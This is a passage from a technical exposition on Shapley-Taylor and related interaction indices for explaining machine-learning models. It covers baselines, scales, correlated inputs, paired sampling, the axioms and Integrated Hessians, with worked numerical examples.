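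Dhamdhere and colleagues prove the same correspondence for every order. The terms for sets smaller than k are the derivatives of f at the point where every feature is absent. The terms for sets of size k make up the remainder, so only those terms average over contexts. At k = 1 the expansion has no derivative terms, and the remainder is the integral of the slope along the diagonal, which is Owen's formula for the Shapley value.

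## Functions for which the split is clean

The identity between a feature's Shapley value and its parts always holds, but the parts may not match the function's coefficients. In the worked example, the pair of features 1 and 2 has a coefficient of 3 but a pair term of 5. A split is clean if each main effect and pair term equals the function's Möbius coefficient for its own set.

### No interaction beyond pairs

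Suppose that F has no interaction among three or more features, so a(T) = 0 for every set T with at least three members. The coefficients of larger sets then drop out of the mixed difference of a pair, which leaves

δᵢⱼF(T) = a({i, j}) for every T.

A weighted average of a constant is that constant, whatever the weights, so I(i, j) = a({i, j}), and the rival indices agree on such functions for the same reason. The main effects are Möbius coefficients for any F, since M(i) = F({i}) − F(∅) = a({i}).

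Dropping the last term of the worked example gives F = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁x₃. Features 1 and 2 now have a mixed difference of 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3 without feature 3 and 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 with it. The main effects are 2, 1 and 0, and the pair terms are 3, −1 and 0, which are the coefficients in F.

For such a function, the explanation also gives the output for every subset S of features. F(S) is the sum of F(∅), the main effects of the features in S, and the interaction terms for the pairs in S. Efficiency alone guarantees this only for the full set N. An analyst can therefore use the explanation to calculate the output with features 2 and 3 both missing, without running the model again.

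The main effects are always clean, and a pair term is clean if no larger interaction contains that pair, even when other pair terms are not. The original worked example has a three-way interaction. If we add a fourth feature and the term 4x₃x₄ to the example, the pair term of features 3 and 4 is 4, because no larger interaction contains both.

The split is clean when a function has no interactions larger than pairs, but it can also be clean when larger interactions cancel. For example, let F equal 1 when exactly three of four features are present and 0 otherwise. Each triple has a coefficient of 1 and the full set has a coefficient of −4. Every main effect and every pair coefficient is zero, and by symmetry and efficiency, so is every pair term. The terms match their coefficients, but because they are all zero, they describe F badly. The terms fully describe a function only when it has no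 interactions larger than pairs.

### Models with numerical inputs

Most models take numbers as inputs, and their formulas say nothing about presence and absence. Suppose that a model is a sum of functions of one or two features each:

f(x) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. The component functions can be curves, steps or anything else. With a baseline b, the component fᵢⱼ has the same value whether or not some third feature is present, so it adds nothing to any three-way mixed difference. The set function F then has no interaction beyond pairs, and the split is clean. The pair term is

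I(i, j) = fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, bⱼ) − fᵢⱼ(bᵢ, xⱼ) + fᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ),

and the main effect of i is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ), plus the change in each of its pair functions when xᵢ replaces bᵢ and the partner stays at its baseline.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a model is a sum of functions of at most k features, the Shapley-Taylor index of order k recovers such a sum, with each term equal to one component. Their theorem covers marginal averaging without further conditions, and conditional averaging only if the features are independent. They also tested the simplest case, k = 1, by fitting an additive model without interactions to US census data and estimating its Shapley values with standard software. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

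Some models meet the condition by design. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, point out that a boosted tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) with a maximum depth of 4 has interactions of at most four features. Each path through a tree tests at most four features. By the same reasoning, a model with a maximum depth of 2 has no interactions beyond pairs, at least in the raw score, which is the sum of the trees' outputs.

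### The product and its baseline

A model can usually be written as a sum of one- and two-feature functions in many ways. Bordt and von Luxburg treat this as an identification problem, which the choice of set function settles. The simplest case is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (b₁, b₂). The four outputs are b₁b₂, x₁b₂, b₁x₂ and x₁x₂, so

- M(1) = (x₁ − b₁)b₂
- M(2) = b₁(x₂ − b₂)
- I(1, 2) = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)
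- φ(1) = M(1) + ½ · I(1, 2) = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2.

Both features can have main effects even though the formula contains only an interaction. Feature 1 has one whenever it differs from its baseline and b₂ is not zero, because changing x₁ then changes the output even with feature 2 absent. The product 2·x₁·x₂ in the earlier sections had no main effects only because its baseline was (0, 0). The next table splits the output for the input (3, 4) against four baselines.

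| Baseline | M(1) | M(2) | I(1, 2) | φ(1) | φ(2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| (2, 5) | 5 | −2 | −1 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

All four splits are clean, but the pair term for the same model and input is 12, 6, −1 or 0, depending on the baseline. With a baseline of (3, 0), the whole output is a main effect of feature 2. A main effect is therefore defined only relative to a baseline, as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay at their baseline values.

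Lenders face this choice in practice. A US lender that declines a credit application must give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain a refusal by comparing the declined applicant with a reference point that the model would accept. They derive the Shapley value of a product in the form above. As reference points, they consider near-maximum values of the predictors, medians, the accepted point closest to the applicant, and the closest one the applicant could reach by changing only some attributes. Their method works with any of these, but the size of an applicant's "income effect" depends on the lender's choice, so an explanation should state which reference point was used.

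The same problem arises with regression coefficients. In *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*, van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2023) fitted models with all two-way products to health data, after centring each continuous variable on its mean. They warn that a main-effect coefficient of zero in such a model means only that the variable has no effect for a fictitious person who is average in every other respect. In their cholesterol model, the effect of age differed clearly between men and women, so no single coefficient for age could describe it.

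Marginal averaging also keeps the split of a product clean, but it matches a baseline at the means only when the two features are uncorrelated. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance σ₁₂, the mean output is μ₁μ₂ + σ₁₂. The main effect of feature 1 is then (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂ − σ₁₂, and the pair term is (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + σ₁₂. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) lists these terms next to those for a baseline. For standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5, the input (1, 1) has main effects of −0.5 each and a pair term of 1.5, while a baseline at the means gives main effects of 0 and a pair term of 1.

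### Interactions from the output scale

Classifiers often add up evidence and then convert the sum into a probability. Logistic regression, for example, adds up log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| one | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 |

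In log-odds, the main effects are both 2 and the pair term is 0. In probability, the main effects are both 0.381 and the pair term is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.280. The features appear to overlap in probability only because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the first feature has already raised it from 0.500 to 0.881.

With two features there can be no larger interaction, so the split of the probability is still clean, although its pair term corresponds to nothing in the additive formula. If a third feature also adds 2 to the log-odds, the split is no longer clean, even though the model still has no interactions in log-odds. The probability with all three present is 0.998, and the mixed difference of the first two features changes from −0.280 to −0.086 when the third is present. The difference between these values, 0.194, is the joint coefficient of the three features. Each pair term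 is −0.215, which is not the coefficient of any set.

In any logistic regression, converting log-odds back to probabilities introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one, according to *Non-significant p-values?*, a paper on interactions in these models. A transformation can also remove interactions, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes. For example, the logarithm turns a product of positive numbers into a sum. But no increasing transformation can remove an interaction in which a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, because such a transformation preserves the direction of every change.

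Nair and colleagues prefer to explain log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale and the models are likely to be simpler there. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives another reason. If two redundant cues support a prediction, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability makes the cue look unimportant. According to *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022), some software for tree models already reports its values on the scale where the model adds its terms.

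Log-odds are better for understanding how a model combines its evidence, but less useful for acting on the probability, as a lender does when working out an expected loss. The lender needs to account for the fact that a probability can't exceed 1, and that near this limit a second favourable feature raises it less than the first. The log-odds scale also doesn't guarantee a clean split. On a data set of sentence pairs, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* fitted an additive function to one model's outputs in log-odds and obtained a median R² of 0.333. Interactions therefore remained on that scale, although a poor additive fit can't show whether they involved pairs of features or larger sets.

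### Interactions from correlated inputs

The copied feature of the first section showed that conditional averaging can produce interactions that the model's formula doesn't contain. Bordt and von Luxburg work out their size for f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. If only x₁ is known, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁. The outputs are therefore F(∅) = 0, F({1}) = (1 + ρ)x₁, F({2}) = (1 + ρ)x₂ and F({1, 2}) = x₁ + x₂, and the mixed difference is

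(x₁ + x₂) − (1 + ρ)x₁ − (1 + ρ)x₂ + 0 = −ρ(x₁ + x₂).

Each feature's main effect includes what that feature predicts about the other, and the pair term subtracts the part that is counted twice. For ρ = 0.5 and the input (2, 0), the main effects are 3 and 0, the pair term is −1, and the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5. Feature 2 adds nothing to the model's sum, but its Shapley value is negative because learning that x₂ = 0, when x₁ = 2 is already known, lowers the expected output from 3 to 2. A baseline of zeros or marginal averaging gives main effects of 2 and 0 and no interaction.

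With three features, conditional averaging also creates a three-way interaction. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5 between every two features. The expected output is 0 when no features are known, 2 when one is known, 8/3 when two are known, and 3 when all three are known. The mixed difference of any pair is 8/3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4/3 when the third feature is absent and 3 − 8/3 − 8/3 + 2 = −1/3 when it is present. The order-2 index gives main effects of 2 and pair terms of −1, even though the model only adds its inputs.

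The proof for sums of one- and two-feature functions fails here because it assumes that a component's value isn't affected by features the component doesn't use. Hu and Wang state this assumption and note that conditional averaging violates it. The presence of x₁ changes the expected value of x₂, which changes the value of any component that contains x₂.

The first section's argument for using baselines and marginal averages therefore applies to pair terms too. However, both methods can combine feature values that never occur together, and so evaluate the model on inputs unlike its training data. Only a fixed baseline keeps correlations out of the pair terms entirely, as the product example showed.

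### A check for larger interactions

When a model's formula is unknown or too complicated to read, a simple check is to compare the mixed difference of i and j with no other features present to their mixed difference with all the others present. The second value equals the first plus the coefficients of every larger set that contains both i and j, so if the two values differ, at least one larger interaction must contain the pair.

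In the original worked example, the check gives two different values for features 1 and 2, 3 and 9, so it detects the three-way interaction. Checking all pairs in a house-price model with 13 features requires the outputs with at most two features present and those with at most two absent, which are 184 of the 8,192 values of F.

A pair's mixed difference can be the same with none of the other features present as with all of them present, even when the function has larger interactions. This can't happen with only three features, because the two values then differ by exactly the triple's coefficient. With more features, larger coefficients can cancel. For example, let F equal 1 when exactly two of four features are present and 0 otherwise. The mixed difference of any pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with neither of the others present, 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 with just one present, and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1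 with both present. Each triple has a coefficient of −3 and the full set has a coefficient of 6, so when both of the others are present, the coefficients of the two triples containing the pair cancel that of the full set. Trying a few contexts of intermediate size would expose this function, so it is worth adding some at random.

Sampling error complicates the comparison when F is an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the interactions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases. Interactions of four and five features appeared with 500 samples for each value of F, but partly disappeared with 5,000. Using all 133,549 training cases changed little more. One precaution is to use the same sample of cases for every value of F. A model with at most pairwise interactions then passes the check exactly, apart from rounding, because the average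 over a fixed sample is a marginal average.

### Paired sampling

Functions with at most pairwise interactions also have Shapley values that are unusually easy to compute. KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, evaluates F on a sample of subsets and fits an additive function to the results by weighted regression. The paired version samples each subset together with its complement, the set of all features not in it. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for these functions once the sample contains enough independent subsets for the regression to have a unique solution.

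To see why, suppose the features in S arrive together. If they arrive first, they add F(S) − F(∅), which consists of their main effects and the interactions inside S. If they arrive last, after the features in N∖S, they add F(N) − F(N∖S), which also includes every interaction between a feature in S and one outside it. The average of the two amounts contains the main effects of S, the interactions inside S, and half of each interaction between S and the other features, which is the sum of the Shapley values of the features in S.

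Each subset and its complement therefore give one exact equation for the Shapley values. With n features, n − 1 independent equations and efficiency determine all of them. For 13 features, this takes 26 values of F, including F(∅) and F(N).

For a function with at most pairwise interactions, averaging each feature's contributions over one ordering and its reverse also gives the exact Shapley values. The SHAP software manual stated this without proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it. Every other feature j comes before i in exactly one of the two orderings, so the average contribution of i contains half of its interaction with j. In the worked example without the three-way term, features 1, 2 and 3 add 2, 4 and −1 in the order 1, 2, 3, and 4, 1 and 0 in the reverse order. The averages are 3, 2.5 and −0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. Hu and Wang had already shown in 2023 that,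 for such functions, a feature's contributions in any context and in the complementary one, which contains all the remaining features, average to its Shapley value.

If two features interact only with each other, one ordering and its reverse also give their exact Shapley values, however complicated the interactions among the remaining features are. Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property because its regression estimates all the values together. In an example with five features, Mayer and Wüthrich found an exact value of −0.8153 for the first feature. A single ordering and its reverse reproduced this value, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave −0.8593.

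Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the KernelSHAP result as a test, by running the paired method on every possible choice of n − 1 independent subsets. They write that F has no interaction beyond pairs if the results all agree, and that it has one otherwise. The second half of this claim is correct. A version with paired orderings illustrates it on the original worked example. The order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give 6, 2.5 and 2.5, while the order 1, 3, 2 and its reverse give 6, 5.5 and −0.5. Because these results differ, F must have an interaction beyond pairs.

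But agreement doesn't prove that larger interactions are absent. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) divide F into an odd part, ½[F(S) − F(N∖S)], and an even part, ½[F(S) + F(N∖S)]. They show that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part and that paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression, so larger interactions confined to the even part can't affect the paired results. For example, the function that equals 1 when exactly two of four features are present has the same value on every subset as on its complement. It is therefore entirely even, and every paired run gives zero for all four features. It passes both the paired test and the comparison of extreme contexts, despite its larger interactions.

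*PolySHAP* (2026) proves the exactness result in a different way. It shows that paired KernelSHAP returns the same Shapley values as a paired regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. This regression perfectly fits any function with at most pairwise interactions, so both methods return exact Shapley values for such functions.

How often trained models come close to the condition depends on their type. Fumagalli and colleagues compared several estimators, including one that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. That estimator did well on several boosted tree models and badly on neural networks. On a language model that classified film reviews, its error was about 35 times that of their own method. They conclude that interactions among five or more features are largely negligible in tree models but not in deep networks. But Bordt and von Luxburg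 found very high-order interactions in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted income. In networks and forests of this kind, the pair terms are likely to contain shares of larger interactions.

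## Where interactions among three or more features go

An order-2 explanation has a term for each feature and each pair of features, but none for a triple. Its terms must sum to F(N) − F(∅), so the value of a three-way interaction has to go into the terms for smaller sets. In the worked example, F = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, the index adds 2, a third of the triple's coefficient, to each pair term and nothing to the main effects. The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms allow this division and many others.

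### The choice that the four axioms leave open

Consider a pure interaction with constant 1 on a set T of t features, where t is at least 2. By the dummy axiom, any term that involves a feature outside T is zero. For interaction indices, Dhamdhere and colleagues state symmetry as a rule about labels: relabelling the features must relabel the terms and change nothing else. (Gevaert and Saeys call this stronger condition anonymity.) All t main effects are therefore equal, all C(t, 2) pair terms are equal, and their values depend only on t. Write m for the share of each member and q for the share of each pair. Efficiency then requires

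t·m + C(t, 2)·q = 1.

This is one equation in two unknowns, so we can choose m freely and calculate q. We can make a separate choice for each size t from 2 to n, which gives 12 free numbers for a model with 13 features. Linearity extends these choices to every function, since every F is a sum of pure interactions. The resulting index satisfies all four axioms whatever we choose.

The table applies four choices to the worked example.

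| m | q | M(1) | M(2) | M(3) | I(1, 2) | I(1, 3) | I(2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/t² | 2/t² | 3.17 | 2.42 | 0.42 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1/t | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2/t | 10 | 10 | 5 | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The terms in every row sum to 11, up to rounding. Setting m = 0 gives the Shapley-Taylor index. Setting m = 1/t² gives an index that applies the Shapley value twice, which Dhamdhere and colleagues mention in a footnote. With m = 1/t, the main effects absorb all the interactions and become Shapley values.

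With m = 1, the main effect of i is F(N) − F(N∖i), the drop in output when only feature i is removed from the full input. Each main effect therefore contains the full value of every interaction its feature takes part in, and the pair terms have to subtract what has been counted more than once. This gives features 1 and 2 a pair term of −7, although they reinforce each other both with and without feature 3. Other indices, such as Faith-Shap, distribute interactions differently.

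### Equal division always returns the Shapley value

In every row of the table, a main effect plus half of the feature's pair terms gives the same Shapley values, 5, 4.5 and 1.5. This holds for any index that satisfies the four axioms. A member of T belongs to t − 1 pairs inside T, so after equal division it receives

m + (t − 1)·q/2.

Multiplying by t gives t·m + C(t, 2)·q, which equals 1 by efficiency. Each member therefore receives 1/t, its Shapley value for the pure interaction, whatever m is. By linearity, the result holds for every F.

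The same argument works at any order of explanation. Suppose each subset of T with s members receives a share q(s). A member of T belongs to C(t − 1, s − 1) of these subsets and receives 1/s of each share. Since C(t − 1, s − 1)/s equals C(t, s)/t, the member's total is 1/t times the sum of all the shares. That sum is 1, so each member receives 1/t.

The n-Shapley values, a family of indices from Bordt and von Luxburg, also return the Shapley value when every interaction term is split equally among its features. Bordt and von Luxburg use this property to draw explanations as bar charts, stacking each feature's shares in one bar. The signed shares in a bar sum to the feature's Shapley value at every order, so changing the order changes only the bar's composition. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* proves the same property for the Shapley-Taylor index, n-Shapley values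 and Faith-Shap.

These indices all agree with the Shapley value, so we need a further condition to choose between them.

### The interaction distribution axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom, interaction distribution. It requires that, for a pure interaction on T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k members has a term of zero. At order 2 this means m = 0, so efficiency gives each pair 1/C(t, 2). At order 1 the axiom has no effect, because only the empty set has fewer than one member, and the four original axioms are enough.

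The axiom combines two requirements that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) treat separately in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. The first, which they call the baseline test for interactions, is that an interaction of at most k features goes entirely to its own set. The second is that an interaction of more than k features goes only to sets of exactly k features. They call an index with this second property top-distributing. At order 2, the baseline test assigns a pure interaction of two features to that pair but does not determine how to distribute an interaction of three or more.

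Together, the five axioms leave no choice about where these interactions go. To see this, we can apply any index of order k that satisfies them to a pure interaction on T with constant 1.

1. By the dummy axiom, every set with a member outside T has a term of zero.
2. By interaction distribution, every set strictly inside T with fewer than k members also has a term of zero.
3. If T has fewer than k members, only T itself remains, and efficiency gives it a term of 1.
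4. If T has k or more members, only its subsets of size k remain. By symmetry their terms are equal, and by efficiency they sum to 1, so each is 1/C(t, k).

The terms for every pure interaction now have only one possible value. By linearity, the same is true of the terms for every function, so at most one index can satisfy the five axioms.

The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies these axioms. Efficiency is the hardest to prove, and Dhamdhere and colleagues prove it by looking at one ordering at a time. Suppose T has at least k members. In any ordering, the last k members of T to arrive have all the other members of T in their context, so the output rises only when all k are present, and their mixed difference is 1. For any other k members of T, some member of T is in neither the set nor its context, so the mixed difference is 0. Each ordering therefore gives the whole interaction to the last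 k members of T to arrive, just as the Shapley value gives it to the last member alone.

In the worked example, the order 3, 1, 2 gives features 1 and 2 a mixed difference of 9, which is the pair's coefficient of 3 plus the triple's coefficient of 6. In the order 1, 2, 3, the 6 goes to features 2 and 3 instead. Each pair fills the last two positions in a third of the orderings, so it receives a third of the 6 on average.

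### The reasons for the axiom and an alternative

Dhamdhere and colleagues want each term below the top size to measure only interactions of its own size, so that a main effect can't accumulate credit from interactions. The pair terms of an order-2 explanation do accumulate credit from larger interactions, so they call these terms "reductive". They regard this as unavoidable when an explanation stops at pairs and keeps efficiency, and point out that the Shapley value is also reductive, since it distributes every interaction across single-feature scores.

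The argument is more persuasive for the main effects than for the pair terms. An interaction among ten features isn't a property of single features or of pairs, so assigning it to the pairs is a convention that keeps the main effects simple.

The alternative in the footnote treats the Shapley value φ(i) as a set function, with a value for each set of features present, and calculates the Shapley values of that function. For a pure interaction on T, φ(i) is 1/t when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. This is also a pure interaction, with constant 1/t, so each of the t features in T receives 1/t².

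Dhamdhere and colleagues write that this method makes the main share equal to the pair share. That is correct if j's influence on φ(i) and i's influence on φ(j) count as separate terms. A single term for the pair contains both, so it gets 2/t², twice the main share. Dhamdhere and colleagues left open which axiom would lead to this assignment.

The drawback is that part of an interaction goes into the main effects even when it involves only two features. For 2·x₁·x₂ with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets a main effect of 0.5, although neither changes the output alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who extend the method to every order under the name recursive Shapley, propose assigning each interaction of up to k features to its own set and using the recursive rule to divide only the larger ones. In the worked example, this change gives main effects of 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67, and pair terms of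 4.33, 0.33 and 1.33. The resulting index satisfies the four original axioms and the baseline test, so even these five conditions allow more than one index.

A different change to the recursive method leads back to the Shapley-Taylor index. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* traces the leak to the second application of the Shapley value, which removes i as well as the other features. Since φ(i) drops to zero when i is absent, i gets part of the credit for its own interactions. If i instead always stays present and only the other features are added or removed, then for a pure interaction on T, φ(i) depends on the other t − 1 members, and each of them receives 1/(t(t − 1)). Adding the influence of j on φ(i) to that of i on φ(j) gives 2/(t(t − 1)), which is 1/C(t, 2). The main effect is the value of φ(i) when every other feature is absent.

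The pair term is therefore the amount that j contributes to i's Shapley value plus the amount that i contributes to j's. For the Shapley-Taylor index, these two amounts are always equal, which is another reason to divide the pair term in half.

### Raising the order of explanation

Only sets of size k receive shares of larger interactions. As k rises, the index therefore divides a given interaction among larger sets, until k equals the number of features in the interaction and their set receives all of it. The table shows this for a pure interaction of four features with constant 1.

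| Order k | Sets that share the interaction | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 single features | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 pairs | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 triples | 1/4 |
| 4 or more | the set of all 4 | 1 |

Very different functions can have the same explanation until k is large enough. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote of n features. For any n above 2, every main effect is zero and every pair term is 2/(n(n − 1)), so they conclude that a majority function consists entirely of interaction. With 13 features, each pair term is 1/78. A function that equals 1 only if all 13 features are present has the same main effects and pair terms, and so does a function that adds 1/78 for every pair that is present.

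| Number of features present | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 13 required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/78 for each pair present | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1 |

Removing one feature doesn't change the vote, reduces the second function to zero, and lowers the third by about 15%. We can't tell from an order-2 explanation which of these will happen, just as we couldn't distinguish x₁ + x₂ from 2·x₁·x₂ by their Shapley values.

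At order 3, the third function becomes distinguishable because its pair terms stay at 1/78 while those of the other two drop to zero. Separating the majority vote from the function that requires all 13 features requires a much higher order. The smallest sets with a nonzero coefficient in the vote have seven members, and their coefficients appear unmixed only from order 8. An order-8 explanation has 7,098 terms, compared with 91 at order 2 and 8,191 at order 13.

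These are extreme functions, and for a model with mostly small interactions a modest increase in k may be enough. But it is hard to know when to stop increasing k. Larger interactions may still exist even if going from order k to order k + 1 leaves the existing terms unchanged and adds only zeros. For example, the function that equals 1 when exactly three of four features are present has only zero terms at orders 1, 2 and 3, and its interactions appear only at order 4.

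Raising the order above 2 does not change the main effects in the Shapley-Taylor index, because they are already Möbius coefficients. In n-Shapley values, by contrast, the single-feature terms can keep changing until the order reaches the number of features. Bordt and von Luxburg computed these values for a nearest-neighbour classifier of income with ten features, and plotted the single-feature term for age against age. At order 1 the points scattered widely, because a person's Shapley value for age also depends on their other features. The scatter shrank at orders 2 and 4, and at order 10 the points formed a well-defined function of age. A plot of the Shapley-Taylor main effect would show a function of age from order 2 onwards, because that effect depends only on the feature's own value once we fix the model and the way of representing absent features.

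At k = n, every term is a Möbius coefficient, so the terms and F(∅) determine F. But there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so the explanation is no shorter than a list of the function's values.

### Deriving the index from a Taylor series

The Taylor series behind the index's name leads to the same terms without the interaction distribution axiom, and it does so at every order. As before, g(p) is the value of Owen's multilinear extension f when every feature is present with probability p. The coefficients of f are the Möbius coefficients, and a product of t variables becomes pᵗ, so

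g(p) = F(∅) + A₁p + A₂p² + … + Aₙpⁿ,

where Aₜ is the sum of the coefficients of all sets of size t.

A Taylor expansion of g at 0 with k − 1 derivative terms keeps A₁ to Aₖ₋₁ and puts everything else in a remainder:

F(N) − F(∅) = A₁ + … + Aₖ₋₁ + ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! · g⁽ᵏ⁾(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

We now divide these totals among individual sets. Let ∂_S f be the mixed partial derivative of f with respect to all the features in S. It equals a(S) at 0, the point where every feature is absent, so each set smaller than k receives its own coefficient. At order 2, these terms are the first derivatives at 0, which are the main effects.

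In the remainder, the kth derivative of g contains only mixed derivatives of k different features, because f is linear in each variable. Each set of k features appears k! times, once for each order of differentiation. Collecting the terms for one set S gives

I(S) = ∫ k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∂_S f(p, …, p) dp.

At order 2 the weight is 2(1 − p), as in the earlier derivation from random arrival times.

We can check that this is the same index using a pure interaction on T with constant 1, where f is the product of the variables in T. If T has at least two members, the first derivative of f at 0 is zero, because changing one factor has no effect while another is zero. The main share is therefore zero without an axiom requiring it. For a pair inside T, the mixed derivative on the diagonal is pᵗ⁻², and the integral of 2(1 − p)pᵗ⁻² is 2/(t(t − 1)), or 1/C(t, 2). The general formula gives 1/C(t, k) in the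 same way. These shares match those from the uniqueness proof, so by linearity the formulas agree for every function.

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the last term a Lagrange remainder, but their formula is the integral form. The Lagrange form replaces the integral with a derivative at a single point ξ between 0 and 1, so at order 2 the remainder would be g″(ξ)/2. In the worked example, where g(p) = 3p + 2p² + 6p³, this gives 2 + 18ξ = 8, so ξ = 1/3. The mixed derivatives at that point are 5, 1 and 2, which are the correct pair terms. But ξ depends on the function, and is about 0.41 for a pure interaction of four features. Evaluating different functions at different points would violate linearity, so the derivation needs the integral.

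The derivation also depends on where the expansion starts. If we expand at p = 1, where every feature is present, we get

F(N) − F(∅) = g′(1) − ∫ p·g″(p) dp.

The main effects are now F(N) − F(N∖i), and the weight for the pair terms is −2p. This is the index with m = 1 from the first table. Starting at 0 therefore has the same effect as imposing the interaction distribution axiom. Starting at 0 suits someone who wants to know what adding features to the baseline does, but starting at 1 is just as reasonable for someone who wants to know what removing them from the actual input does.

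### Continuous inputs

The Shapley-Taylor index uses only the model's outputs with each feature either present or absent. If the inputs are numerical, this leaves out the outputs at values between the baseline and the actual input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 2). The Shapley value divides the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the two features, which they consider intuitively wrong given the powers in the formula. Equal shares are a reasonable measure of what happens when a feature is absent, since returning either one to its baseline takes the output to zero, but a less reasonable account of how the output grew as both features moved from 0 to 2.

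Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method for neural networks, addresses that second question. It integrates the model's slope in the direction of feature i along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, then multiplies the result by xᵢ − bᵢ. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, it gives 100/101 of the output to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2. Owen's formula for the Shapley value is Integrated Gradients applied to the multilinear extension, with the all-absent corner as the baseline and the all-present corner as the input.

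Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested extending their index in the same way, by integrating second derivatives of the model itself. They left open whether some equivalent of the interaction distribution axiom would make such a method unique, and how well it would work for networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

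Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a method of this kind, called Integrated Hessians. (The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives.) They apply Integrated Gradients to its own output, to measure how much feature j affects the score of feature i. For two different features the result is

Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ,

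with α and β both running from 0 to 1. The full interaction of the pair is Γ(i, j) + Γ(j, i), and the main effect Γ(i, i) is whatever remains of i's Integrated Gradients score after subtracting Γ(i, j) for every other j. Janizek and colleagues prove that the method satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry. In one demonstration, they compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer correctly classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network classified it as negative, and most of the interactions it had learned were negative.

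Integrated Hessians is the continuous counterpart of the method in the footnote. If we apply it to the multilinear extension, the weight on a pair's mixed derivative at position p is −2p·ln p, instead of the 2(1 − p) used by Shapley-Taylor. For a pure interaction of t features, this weight gives each pair 2/t² of the interaction, the same share it gets when we apply the Shapley value twice.

It therefore has the same leak. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* works through the function x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros. At the input (1, 3), the output is 10, and the interaction contributes 9 of it.

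| Method | Main effect of feature 1 | Main effect of feature 2 | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Integrated Hessians gives feature 2 a main effect of 4, although changing x₂ from 0 to 3 while x₁ stays at 0 has no effect on the output. Its main effects therefore mean something different from those of the Shapley-Taylor index, and the two are not directly comparable.

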